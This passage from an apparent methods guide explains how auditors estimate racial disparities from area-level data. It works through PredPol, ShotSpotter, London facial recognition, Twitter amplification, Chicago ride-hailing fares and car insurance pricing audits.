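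The election tests also had cleaner data than most audits. In North Carolina, each precinct's racial make-up and party totals came from the same list, so they covered exactly the same people. An auditor usually combines an agency's counts of flags with census estimates of who lives in each area, and any mismatch between the two adds to the errors measured in these tests.

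## Observed deployments that act on places

Some AI systems make decisions about places instead of people, such as which streets a police force should patrol. If the system treats everyone in an area alike, an auditor can calculate each group's exposure from where the treatment went and who lives there, without individual records.

Suppose the system in the invented city directs patrols instead of flagging claimants, and the figures of 6%, 8%, 11% and 14% are the shares of evenings on which it sends a patrol through each area. Everyone in Area 4 has a patrol nearby on 14% of evenings, whatever their group. The table has no hidden cells, so the bounds of −14.6 to +20.5 points no longer matter. The neighbourhood model assumes that neighbours have the same outcome, which is now true because of how the system works. The average minority resident has a patrol nearby on 11.7% of evenings and the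 average other resident on 8.0%, so the true gap is 3.7 points, but ecological regression still gives 10. The extra 6.3 points are a contextual effect, since people of the same group have a patrol nearby more often where the minority share is higher.

Exposure in this sense covers only what the system does to the place where someone lives. Whether an officer stops a particular resident also depends on the officer and the resident, so an auditor who asks about stops or arrests faces the problem of hidden cells again.

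### One price for each ZIP code

The clearest real case is a price list that varied by ZIP code. For *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, Vafa, Haigh and colleagues (2015) collected the prices that the American test-preparation company quoted in 32,989 ZIP codes and found three different prices for the same online package. The website required a ZIP code before it showed a price, so everyone who entered the same code saw the same price.

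In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, ProPublica journalists Larson, Mattu and Angwin (2015) improved on the students' program and looked at the company's most expensive package, which cost between $6,600 and $8,400. They matched the prices to census data for 26,892 ZIP code areas and found that Asians were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices.

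An auditor can get this ratio from two numbers. Write *s* for the group's share of residents in the affected areas and *p* for its share of residents everywhere. The total numbers of people cancel out, which leaves

relative exposure = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

According to ProPublica's news story, Asians make up 4.9% of the US population and more than 8% of the population in the higher-priced areas. With *s* at 8.5%, the formula gives 1.8 without any assumption about how people behave.

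The ratio describes residents, though, and few residents shop for tutoring at these prices. The journalists did not know who visited the site, who bought the package or what race the buyers were. Their paper mostly uses the word "quoted", which is accurate. The news story is less precise in one place, where it applies the 1.8 figure to customers in areas with many Asian residents, even though the calculation compared groups of people rather than areas.

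Larson and colleagues also tested whether income explained the pattern. Among ZIP codes with a median income below the national median, Asians were 2.2 times as likely as others to live in a higher-priced area. Among richer ZIP codes the ratio was 1.4. The company quoted its top price in one ZIP code in Flushing, New York, where 70.5% of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884. The disparity therefore exists among poorer ZIP codes, but poor Asian families did not necessarily face higher prices than poor families in general, because a ZIP code's median income may differ from that of its Asian residents.

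The company set prices for whole regions, charging $8,400 across the entire New York City area and $7,200 in most of California, so the ZIP codes provide less evidence about the cause than their large number suggests. It said that prices followed its costs and local competition, and that journalists and Democrats were also more likely to live where prices were high. The results held when Larson and colleagues left out New York City, but there were too few pricing regions to tell from the prices whether the Asian share of the population had influenced them.

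### Patrol boxes smaller than the census areas

PredPol was one of the first crime-prediction products and reportedly the most widely used. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, derived it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks. The software used the time, place and type of past crime reports to predict where crime would occur during a particular police shift, and marked those places on a map as boxes 500 feet on each side. The company advised officers to spend their free time in the boxes.

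In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo, two news sites, published the first independent audit of PredPol's actual predictions in cities across the United States. Gizmodo had found the predictions through links on the Los Angeles police department's website to an unsecured server. The reporters excluded foreign clients, agencies with less than six months of data and predictions made outside contract dates. That left 5.9 million predictions for 38 city and county agencies between February 2018 and January 2021.

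For each jurisdiction, the analysis counted the predictions in every census block group and ranked the block groups by that count. It then compared the residents of the top 5% and the bottom 5% with the jurisdiction's whole population.

| Of 38 jurisdictions | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share above the jurisdiction's in the most-targeted block groups | 25 | 21 | 8 |
| Group's share above the jurisdiction's in the least-targeted block groups | 6 | 7 | 28 |
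| Most of the group lived in block groups targeted less than the median | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Median rank correlation with the number of predictions | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.26 |

To allow for the margins of error in the census figures, the reporters repeated the analysis with high and low population estimates and published the lowest result each time.

The main finding was that in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. If that count includes jurisdictions where only one group's share was higher, each jurisdiction had two ways to qualify, and 32 is weaker evidence than it appears. The figures for White residents are better evidence. Their share was higher than average in the most-targeted block groups in only 8 jurisdictions, and in the least-targeted block groups in 28.

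The rank correlations in the last row compare two orderings of the same block groups, on a scale from −1 (exact opposites) to 1 (identical). The median correlations are all weak, but individual correlations varied a lot between jurisdictions. The Markup suggests that this may be because some places are much more segregated than others. A count of predictions per block group is a crude measure of exposure, since a box in a large block group may be far from most of its residents.

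A group gap in exposure would compare the average number of predictions near each group's homes. None of these figures does that, but the audit comes closest for Jacksonville, Texas. At least 83% of the town's Black residents lived in block groups with more than 7,500 predictions in under two years, compared with at least 23% of its White residents. The company objected that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts and so received repeat predictions. The reporters kept the data because the police had received those predictions. Repeats would inflate the counts but would not obviously change which neighbourhoods had the most.

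The exact calculation from the start of this section does not quite apply to PredPol, because neighbours did not all have the same exposure. A prediction box covers just under six acres, or about one city block, while the block groups in the audit had an average of 28 blocks and 1,600 residents.

Suppose Area 2 of the invented city has two halves of 500 residents each, with 250 minority residents in the first half and 50 in the second. The area's patrol rate is 8%, but every patrol goes to the first half, so that half has a patrol on 16% of evenings and the other has none. Minority residents of Area 2 then have a patrol nearby on 13.3% of evenings, and other residents on 5.7%. The citywide gap is 5.3 points, but an auditor with only area-level figures would still calculate 3.7.

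To see whether PredPol's boxes clustered in this way, The Markup used block-level data from the 2010 census, the most recent available. It kept only the 135 block groups that had at least one prediction and whose Black, Latino and White populations had changed by no more than 20% by 2018. In 89 of these block groups, the block with the most predictions had a larger Black or Latino share than the block group's median block. In 36 of the 46 block groups with a White majority, the predictions most often fell on blocks with more Black or Latino residents. In one majority-White block group in the Northridge neighbourhood of Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino.

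The main analysis therefore probably understated the disparity. The average within-area gap was positive, so an estimate from block groups is a lower bound. However, the check covers only 135 block groups, 2% of the total, and neighbourhoods with stable populations may not be typical. It also measures how often the most-targeted block had more Black or Latino residents, but not how much more exposure those residents had as a result.

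Some boxes contained no homes. The reporters looked at where predictions fell in the ten jurisdictions that did not follow the general pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many were in the car parks of shopping centres and other businesses in affluent White neighbourhoods. In Piscataway, New Jersey, many were for traffic offences on major roads. The audit counted all of these predictions as exposure for the people living nearby. Leaving them out would probably have widened the measured disparity. It would also have left out the shoppers and drivers a patrol would meet there, and the census does not record who they are.

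### From predictions to arrests

A prediction affects people only if officers act on it, and the reporters could find very little evidence of whether they did. They filed more than 100 public records requests, but only Plainfield, New Jersey, provided more than a few days of data on where officers had gone. According to The Markup's follow-up article, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), those officers had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations. Plainfield officials said that even these visits were coincidences, since they had never used the software to direct patrols. In Los Angeles, an inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations.

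Eleven departments supplied arrest records. In all 11, the most-targeted block groups had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, and higher percentages of Black or Latino residents. But the arrest rate in those areas was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. This suggests that PredPol mostly sent officers to places where they were already making arrests. Arrests per resident are area averages, so they do not show whom the police arrested or whether those people lived there.

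Six cities provided individual records that included race. In each city, police stopped, searched, arrested or used force against Black people at higher rates than people of any other racial group. The records are good evidence of a disparity in policing in those cities, but the reporters could not link any of the incidents to a prediction, so the records are not evidence about the software.

An arrest at the time and place of a prediction is not enough to show that the prediction led to it. At Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made 2,900 predictions over 29 months, compared with 154 in a majority-White area about four miles away. The Markup's news story describes a man's arrest there for trespassing and weapons possession at a time when the software had predicted a crime. His partner, who lived in the complex with their children, then received an eviction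 notice, which she attributed to the arrest. The deputy police chief said that the prediction had not led to the arrest, and that officers spent a lot of time at Buena Vista because police programmes focused on it. None of the 38 departments could name an arrest that came directly from a prediction.

### Whether crime explains the pattern

PredPol, which had by then renamed itself Geolitica, agreed that the reports appeared to come from its software but called the data incomplete and erroneous. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected to the extra shifts in Jacksonville and said the files for at least 20 departments included test predictions from after they had stopped using the product. The reporters had already removed those predictions. On the disparity, MacDonald replied that the software had no information about who lived in an area. He said some areas had more boxes because their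 residents reported more crime.

Singal (2022), in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)*, makes a stronger version of this argument. The audit did not compare the predictions with actual crime, and an accurate system would predict more crime where there is more of it. The Markup had pointed out that White victims of violent crime report it less often than Black victims, which would skew the software's input. Singal answers that this difference is small. In federal surveys from 2006 to 2010, 54% of White victims and 46% of Black victims did not report the crime. In 2008, Black people were more than twice as likely as White people to be victims of a completed violent crime, and the gap for murder was much larger.

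Singal is right that the audit lacks a crime baseline. A baseline would help show whether the disparity was justified, but it would not change the exposure figures. Courts likewise consider a disparity and its justification separately in Title VII cases. Singal's figures describe individuals nationwide, so applying them to the neighbourhoods of 38 jurisdictions requires an inference from groups to places, the reverse of the usual inference from places to groups. This is plausible, but only local crime counts could confirm it.

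An auditor with crime counts for each block group could divide the number of predictions there by the number of crimes and check whether the ratio rises with the Black or Latino share of residents. The obvious source for those counts is police crime reports, which the algorithm also learned from. A close match between predictions and reports would show that the software worked as designed, but not that the reports were a fair record of crime.

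Singal also objects to treating patrols as a harm. In a Gallup poll from the summer of 2020, 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. Area data show how many patrols a group would receive but not whether its members would be better or worse off, so auditors should state which they assume. If patrols are a benefit, the same figures would mean that PredPol disadvantaged White residents.

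In a 2018 study of Indianapolis, the company's founders themselves calculated that PredPol would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. They devised a version of the algorithm that spread patrols more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said that the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The founders had concluded from an earlier trial in Los Angeles that the software was no worse than human analysts in its effect on arrests of people of colour.

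The Markup's 2023 follow-up made the argument from accuracy look weaker. The reporters checked 23,631 Plainfield predictions from 2018 against crimes later reported to the police, leaving out places officers had visited. Fewer than 100 predictions, under half a percent, matched the type, place and shift of a reported crime. For burglary the figure was 0.1%. These rates are very low for a product sold on its precision. They don't fully rebut Singal's argument, because the article gives no hit rate for boxes placed at random, and a system can miss the exact block and shift but still identify the neighbourhoods with the most crime.

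By the time of the 2021 audit, only 15 of the 38 agencies were still customers, and two of those had stopped using the software. Los Angeles, the company's original partner, had dropped it in 2020. Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and was acquiring some of its intellectual property, but said it had not bought any of the crime-prediction code.

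### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's best-known product, is a network of microphones that detects gunshots and alerts the police. In 2024 WIRED obtained a leaked list of 25,580 sensor locations and matched them to census data. It found that nearly 70% of the people living in a neighbourhood with at least one sensor were Black or Latino (quoted by Jannene in Urban Milwaukee). In Milwaukee, the sensors covered the mostly Black near north side and the mostly Hispanic near south side, and no majority-White neighbourhood had one.

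The 70% is *s* in the formula for relative exposure, and it means little without *p*, the Black and Latino share of everyone who could have had a sensor nearby. If *p* was 50% across the cities with ShotSpotter, Black and Latino residents were 2.3 times as likely as others to live near a sensor. If *p* was 70%, there was no disparity within those cities taken together. The right *p* depends on whose decision the auditor wants to examine. A comparison of neighbourhoods within a city tests where the sensors were placed, while a national comparison also reflects which cities chose to buy the system.

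The leaked list was also out of date in places. All the sensors it showed in Cleveland were in one police district on the southeast side, because they dated from a pilot before the citywide expansion (Axios, *Cleveland's mapped ShotSpotter sensors were from pilot before citywide expansion*, 2024). An auditor who relied on the list would have misjudged who lived near a sensor.

The company's defence resembles PredPol's. A senior vice president told WIRED that the company placed sensors after consulting police departments, based on the prevalence of gun violence. An auditor could test this by comparing sensors with shootings in each neighbourhood. The comparison is more reliable if the data on shootings come from hospital or death records, because the sensors add to the gunshots that police hear about.

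A map of sensors doesn't show what happens after an alert. To find out whether Black residents are more likely to be stopped when officers arrive, the auditor would need the dispatch records and the race of each person stopped. Sound also carries across census boundaries, so some people in a neighbourhood without a sensor may live within range of one.

### Facial recognition and people passing through

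London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, mostly from vans with cameras, to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The system acts on a place because everyone who walks past gets the same scan, but those people do not necessarily live there.

London Assembly (2025) published an analysis of live facial recognition by researchers for the Green Party, whose Assembly member Zoë Garbett opposes the technology. Of the 180 deployments in 2024, 92 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the London average. These included Thornton Heath in Croydon, where the proportion is 40.1%. The researchers had to approximate the locations from figures for whole boroughs. For 2025, South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that almost half of the deployments were in wards where the proportion was above the London average.

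Whether 51% is high depends on how many areas are above the average, and neither publication gives that number. Two of the four areas in the invented city have a minority share above the city's 47.5%, so police choosing areas at random would send about half their vans there. If only a third of London's areas had an above-average Black share, 51% would be a clear excess.

Counting deployments also gives a quiet high street the same weight as Piccadilly Circus. In Westminster, which includes the West End, cameras scanned more than a million faces in 34 deployments during 2025, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That is about 30,000 per deployment, compared with an average of about 5,000 across London in 2024. Most of those faces presumably belonged to tourists, shoppers and commuters.

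Suppose a van scans 1,000 people on a shopping street in Area 4 of the invented city. If half of them live in Area 4 and half come from Area 1, the camera scans 450 minority members from Area 4 and 50 from Area 1. Half the people scanned belong to the minority, although 90% of Area 4's residents do. The neighbourhood model would still be exact if the auditor knew who was on the street, but the census records only where people live.

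The police cannot supply the missing figures afterwards. According to a summary of the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but it means nobody can use those data to work out how many of them were Black.

Records of alerts and arrests do exist for individuals. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, and that the system falsely identified 10 people. Eight of the 10 were Black. If 40% of the people scanned had been Black, as in Thornton Heath, and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the 10 would be Black about once in 80 times. This is a reason for concern even with so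 few cases, but it does not identify the cause. A false match may be more likely for someone who resembles the people on the watchlist, and an investigator at the campaign group Big Brother Watch told South East Londoner that the watchlist itself disproportionately targets ethnic minorities.

The police attribute the demographic imbalance in alerts to where they deploy the cameras, which they say is mainly in crime hotspots. These hotspots often overlap with deprived communities. In the High Court, Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom officers had stopped near London Bridge after the system confused him with his brother, and the director of Big Brother Watch argued that the force's policy left officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras. In April 2026 the court ruled that the policy was lawful because it limited deployments to defined uses and identified hotspots from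 crime data, intelligence and the force's operational experience. The case did not test whether the location of deployments is enough to explain the imbalance.

The judges refused to rely on the claimants' expert reports about how much of London the policy covered because the reports did not help to resolve the legal question. The claimants had not developed their concerns about ethnic minorities into a separate legal challenge, and the judges called the risk of race discrimination "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The ruling is therefore not evidence for or against a disparity in exposure.

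A better audit of exposure is now possible, at least for where police deploy the cameras. In a letter published alongside Garbett's *live facial recognition consultation response*, London's Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime writes that the force publishes the location, alerts and arrests for each deployment. An auditor could weight each location by the number of faces scanned there and estimate who uses each street, perhaps by briefly surveying passers-by.

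The force is also starting to use static cameras. It tried them out in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* describes a plan to introduce them across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. A static camera on a local shopping street will scan many of the same residents repeatedly, so census data may be a fairly good guide to who is exposed there, but they will remain a poor guide in Soho.

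In November 2026, 100 officers began a trial of handheld facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). A facial recognition van scans everyone on the street the police choose, but an officer with a handheld device chooses whom to scan. People on the same street therefore no longer have the same exposure, and a map of where officers used the devices would not show which group they scanned more often.

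## Observed deployments that act on people

An AI system that ranks, prices or scores individuals can treat two neighbours differently. A fraud system may flag one and clear the other, whereas a patrol passes both their homes. The hidden cells therefore affect the group gap again, which in the invented city could be anything from −14.6 to +20.5 points.

Auditors of such systems often have more than area totals. They may know the outcome of every post, ride or policy and lack only the race of the person behind it. These records still do not give the outcome counts for each group. Someone who has a list of all 140 flagged residents of Area 4, but does not know which of them belong to the minority, knows no more about the group gap than someone with only the total. Individual records do let the auditor compare similar cases, such as rides of the same length, before comparing areas.

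### Visibility on Twitter

Twitter's Home Timeline used an algorithm to choose and order the posts each user saw. In *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022), working for Twitter, asked whether the algorithm gave posts by users of some racial groups more visibility than posts by others. Twitter did not collect its users' race, so the team assigned tens of millions of American users who had tweeted in early September 2021 to the county where each logged in most often, and used census figures for the county's racial make-up.

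Authors with many followers or many tweets naturally get more views, so the team adjusted for both:

normalised impressions = unique impressions / [(1 + tweets) × (1 + followers)]

They called a user "amplified" if this figure was above that of the median American user, so half of all users are amplified by definition. They regressed the share of amplified users across 3,099 counties on the Black share of residents, and separately on the White share. The results below give counties with more Twitter users more weight.

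| Share of county residents | Coefficient | 95% interval | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.052 | 0.032 to 0.073 | 0.8% |
| White | −0.145 | −0.161 to −0.129 | 9.5% |

If one county's Black share is 10 percentage points higher than another's, its share of amplified users is on average about half a point higher; if its White share is 10 points higher, its share of amplified users is on average about 1.5 points lower.

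According to the audit's text, the size of a county's Black population is "not significantly associated" with visibility. But the interval in the team's own table excludes zero, as does the interval from their unweighted regression, 0.036 to 0.083. The association is small, positive and statistically significant.

A second analysis splits the counties at the median Black share and compares histograms of amplification. It does not support the text either, because it includes no significance test. The "means" it reports for the two halves, 30.4 and 31.6, appear to be the average number of counties per bar rather than percentages of amplified users, since multiplying them by 50 bars gives 1,519 and 1,580 counties, which add up to exactly 3,099.

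The White result is also easy to misread as a comparison with Black users. A county's White, Black and remaining shares add up to 100%, so the White association can be divided between the other two groups using the published figures. About three-quarters of it comes from the share of residents who are neither Black nor White. A single regression that included all the groups would have made this visible.

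These coefficients are ecological regression estimates. Under Goodman's assumption of constant rates, Black users would be about 5 points more likely than other users to be amplified. Belli and colleagues do not claim this, and they point out that a county with an above-average Black population and many amplified users could have no amplified Black users. The accounting identity shows when this can happen. If 40% of a county's users are Black and half of all users are amplified, the amplified users could all come from the other 60%. If 60% are Black, at least one in six Black users must be amplified.

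Defining the outcome so that half of all users have it makes the bounds especially wide. Suppose the system in the invented city flagged 46%, 48%, 51% and 54% of residents in the four areas, 40 points more than before in each. Regression would still estimate a gap of 10 points and the neighbourhood model a gap of 3.7, but the bounds would widen to −39.6 and +50.6 points.

The team also acknowledge that they did not control for whether a county is urban or rural. If tweets from cities reach more people regardless of who writes them, and Black users are more likely to live in cities, the slope includes a contextual effect. An effect of 5 points would reduce the estimated gap to zero, and a larger one would reverse it.

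If the ranking algorithm helps some authors gain followers, adjusting for followers by dividing by their number removes part of the algorithm's own impact. Jung and colleagues describe this problem as included-variable bias. Belli and colleagues note that nine days of tweets cannot show how small differences in visibility compound into differences in follower growth.

The audit shows that in September 2021, authors in counties with a larger White share were somewhat less likely to be amplified, and authors in counties with a larger Black share were slightly more likely to be. It does not establish whether the algorithm favoured or disadvantaged Black users. The team released the county file with 119 columns of census data, so any auditor could add covariates for urban status, age and income and then run a sensitivity analysis. Twitter could have asked a random sample of users in a few hundred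 counties for their race, to find out whether Black users were more or less visible than others in the same county. If that difference and the contextual effect were both positive, the gap would be between zero and 5 points in Black users' favour.

### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft to report their trips, and it publishes the records without details about the riders. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, used 100.7 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. Removing shared rides and incomplete records left about 68 million solo trips. For each census tract, they averaged the fare per mile separately for trips that began there and trips that ended there, then compared the averages with the tract's demographics.

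Their measure is Cohen's *d*, a difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. For a threshold such as 20% non-white residents,

*d* = (mean fare below the threshold − mean fare above it) / standard deviation

The researchers repeated this for thresholds across the whole range and took a weighted average. A negative number means that fares are higher where the trait is more common. The paper's summary describes "younger" and more educated neighbourhoods, but the researchers measured the share of residents over 40 and the share with no more than a high school education. Positive numbers for these two traits therefore mean that fares are higher in younger and better-educated tracts.

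| Trait of the tract | Fare per mile, pick-up | Fare per mile, drop-off | Seconds per mile, drop-off | Taxi fare per mile, drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| High school or less | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The convention is easy to misread. *Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas* (Lu, 2020), a news report of the study, reverses the direction of the published paper's results for education and house prices.

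The averages also hide a lot of variation between thresholds. Tracts with less than 5% non-white residents had fares about 1.10 standard deviations below those of all other tracts, but at a threshold of 60% the difference was only 0.15. The weighting method comes from medical meta-analysis, which combines separate studies, but here every threshold divides the same tracts. None of these numbers shows the differences in dollars.

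### Who took the rides, and how far they went

The data record trips, and the person who pays for a trip to a neighbourhood may not live there. Block Club Chicago, a local news site, opens its report on the study with a rider who lives in Lakeview East and works for an arts education charity. Her job takes her to schools on the South and West Sides, where she finds even short rides cost $20 to $30, compared with about $12 near home. Her rides fit the study's pattern, but the census figures for the South Side don't describe her because she doesn't live there.

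Fare per mile is also a questionable measure of price. If every ride costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile, a two-mile ride costs $3.00 a mile and a ten-mile ride costs $1.80 a mile. Areas where people take short trips will therefore look expensive, even though the company applies the same rule to every ride.

Leccese (2024), in *Taxing Ride-sharing*, provides figures from the same city records that help to test this. They cover 29 weekdays before a new city tax took effect in January 2020, and they group together community areas where at least 60% of residents belong to one racial group. The White group leaves out the Loop, Chicago's business district. For trips that began after 10 a.m., the average prices were:

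| Destination | Black areas, per ride | White areas, per ride | Black areas, per mile | White areas, per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Loop | $16.40 | $13.87 | $2.28 | $3.17 |
| Other job centres | $16.09 | $11.88 | $3.05 | $4.44 |
| Elsewhere | $12.72 | $15.25 | $3.99 | $3.34 |

Trips from Black areas cost less per mile than trips from White areas if they went to the Loop or another job centre, and more if they went anywhere else. In every row, the areas with the higher price per mile have the lower price per ride, which is what differences in trip length would produce. The morning figures follow the same pattern. Weighting all trips equally gives $3.49 a mile from Black areas and $4.04 from White areas, the reverse of what a reader of the 2020 study would expect. A disparity that changes direction with the weighting is weak evidence about a pricing algorithm, though both results can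 be right, because Pandey and Caliskan give every tract the same weight regardless of its number of trips and combine all non-white groups.

In Pandey and Caliskan's results, the effect sizes for seconds per mile closely match those for fare per mile at drop-off for three of the four traits. Rides to non-white tracts were slower, and slower rides would cost more per mile if fares included a charge for time. The researchers accept that trip duration may explain the difference in fares. They add that demand was lower in non-white and poor tracts, which should have reduced surge pricing, and suggest that drivers may have avoided these areas, leaving too few cars to meet even the low demand. They could not test this because the companies do not publish data on ride requests or driver supply.

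The taxi figures are the best evidence against slow traffic as the explanation for higher ride-hailing fares. Taxi meters also charge for distance and usually for waiting time, but taxi fares per mile showed no significant association with a tract's non-white share or its poverty. The mix of trips could still explain the difference, as people may use taxis and ride-hailing for different journeys. Comparing the two on the same routes at the same hours would have been far more informative.

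### The companies' replies and later analyses

Uber told Lu that the study might have missed relevant factors such as land use, trip purpose and time of day, and warned against equating correlation with causation. Lyft made a similar point, and later called the analysis "deeply flawed" and said that race played no part in its pricing, according to Block Club Chicago. Pricing can have a disparate impact without using race as an input, so Lyft's last point does not rule it out. The omitted factors are a more serious objection because they affect whether people paid more for the same service.

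Pandey and Caliskan replied that their findings "cannot provide direct insights on causality" but do measure an unintentional disparate impact on disadvantaged groups living in particular neighbourhoods. They are right about causality, but their claim about disparate impact goes beyond the data, which don't show where the riders lived.

A better approach is to estimate a standard fare for each trip and compare how far actual fares differ from it in each area. Slee (2024), in *Some questions about Uber's "upfront" pricing*, estimated standard fares in Chicago from a rate per mile and a rate per minute. In June 2024, fares were well above the standard only for pick-ups in four central areas and at the two airports. This makes a general surcharge on non-white neighbourhoods unlikely in that month, though Slee did not test for race and there could still be a smaller difference. Fares typically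 differed from the standard by about $3.60 before 2021 and $8.50 afterwards, as Uber moved to setting a price for each trip. Findings from 2019 may therefore be a poor guide to how the algorithms work now.

In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an imitation of the fare algorithm from 81 million trips in 2023 and used it to predict what each taxi trip would have cost as a ride-hailing trip. The predicted fare was clearly lower for about 15% of taxi trips and clearly higher for under 1%. They did not compare areas by race, but their method would suit that purpose because it prices identical trips. Its main weakness is that its predictions are typically off by $5.35 per ride.

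*Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) reports that by 2023 the total cost of a trip was substantially lower in the South Side and the far south of the city than elsewhere, a gap that was much smaller in 2019. The study treats this as a sign of growing inequality among drivers. A low fare helps the rider and hurts the driver, so an auditor has to specify whose outcome the numbers represent. The records don't include the race of either person.

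Leccese's main result shows how measuring change over time can strengthen an area-level audit. The 2020 tax raised the price of a ride from Black areas by between $0.91 and $2.44, depending on the type of trip, compared with between $0.72 and $2.06 from White areas. The number of rides fell only in Black and Hispanic areas. Because each area is compared with itself, permanent differences in traffic or land use cannot explain these changes. The findings are still about areas, but they are stronger evidence than a comparison of fare levels.

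The original study's data support only the claim that, on average, tracts with a larger non-white share had higher fares per mile in 2018 and 2019. A regression on individual trips, controlling for distance, duration, hour and destination, would have shown whether similar trips cost more in those tracts.

### Car insurance quotes in Illinois

Car insurers set each driver's price using things like age, claims history and address. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, reanalysed quotes that ProPublica had collected in 2017 from 34 Illinois insurers in 923 ZIP codes. The imaginary customer was always a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and only her address changed.

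This design removes the hidden cells for one type of driver, because two such teachers in the same ZIP code would get the same quote from the same insurer whatever their race, just as two Princeton Review customers in the same ZIP code would get the same price. The average quote was $482 a year in the 104 majority-minority ZIP codes, where at least half the residents were non-white, 35% more than the $356 average in the others. The average insurance loss per vehicle, a measure of risk, was only 12% higher. After controlling for that measure and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker found that every insurer charged between $34 and $158 a year more in the majority-minority ZIP codes.

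All 34 insurers failed the fairness test, which required both a price difference of less than 5% of the average premium and a price ratio of at least 0.80 between the two groups of areas. The result depends on the chosen tolerance. The insurer with the smallest difference charged one group about 9% more, so it would have passed if the test had used only the ratio.

Huang and Hooker's main contribution is to show that the usual standard errors can be too large or too small in audits of insurance quotes. An insurer's software always returns the same quote for the same profile, so the scatter around a regression line comes from parts of the pricing formula that the auditor has left out. The correct standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones.

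They also tested whether the risk measure was acting as a proxy for race by checking how much its coefficient moved when they added a marker for majority-minority ZIP codes. The shift was not significant at any insurer under the usual formula but was significant at all 34 under their corrected one. They flagged the 16 insurers where it exceeded 10%. These results add less than they seem to, because the algebra of regression makes the shift equal to the insurer's price gap multiplied by a factor that depends only on the ZIP codes, about 0.09 here for every insurer. Any insurer with a price gap will therefore show a proportional shift.

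The loss figures are averages across all insurers from 2012 to 2014, and the industry objected that they do not capture each company's own risk. Huang and Hooker accept this limit and present the results as an illustration of their method. McCartan and Kuriwaki's sensitivity analysis would show how strong an unmeasured risk factor would have to be to eliminate the gap.

The quotes show that insurers charged this one customer more in majority-minority ZIP codes than the available measure of risk explains. To estimate the gap between groups, an auditor should weight each ZIP code's quote by the number of minority and other residents, as the neighbourhood model does, instead of splitting the ZIP codes at 50% minority. The result would still cover only the part of the price that depends on address. For instance, if minority drivers have lower credit scores than their neighbours and insurers charge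 more for lower scores, the gap in real premiums is larger.

### Real premiums in England and Wales

British researchers have studied real customers whose ethnicity was known only by area. In 2022, the charity Citizens Advice compared prices in eight postcodes and found that people in those with a high proportion of people of colour paid at least £280 a year more, according to WiredGov. The charity said everyone in such a postcode paid the higher price, regardless of ethnicity.

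*Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a study by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, examined whether people in areas with larger minority populations pay more for car insurance. The FCA matched data on 6 million policies, including insurers' predicted and actual claims costs, to the ethnic make-up of local areas with 1,000 to 3,000 residents. The policies came from insurers covering over half the market. In December 2025 the FCA reported that people in some areas with larger minority populations may pay more, but mostly because claims there cost more, according to Croucher (2025), in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*. The FCA concluded that differences in risk "overwhelmingly" explain the differences in price.

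This is much stronger evidence on risk than the Illinois study has. The two studies do not contradict each other, since they cover different countries and the Illinois regression had only one rough measure of risk. The data on actual claims are particularly valuable because an insurer's predicted costs may contain the bias the auditor is looking for, so controlling for them alone could make a biased price look justified.

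The British finding is about why prices differ between areas, and it may justify the disparity in premiums without removing it. Area-level ethnicity data also cannot show whether minority customers pay more than white neighbours with the same risk. If an insurer charged minority customers £50 too much in every area, average premiums would exceed what risk explains by £5 in an area with 10% minority customers and by £45 in one with 90%. A regression on area minority shares would detect that pattern, but it could miss an overcharge that shrinks as the minority share rises, just as it misses the gap under local quotas. A survey of the ethnicity of a few thousand policyholders, matched to their premiums and claims, would test for such overcharging directly.

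### Rents and pricing software

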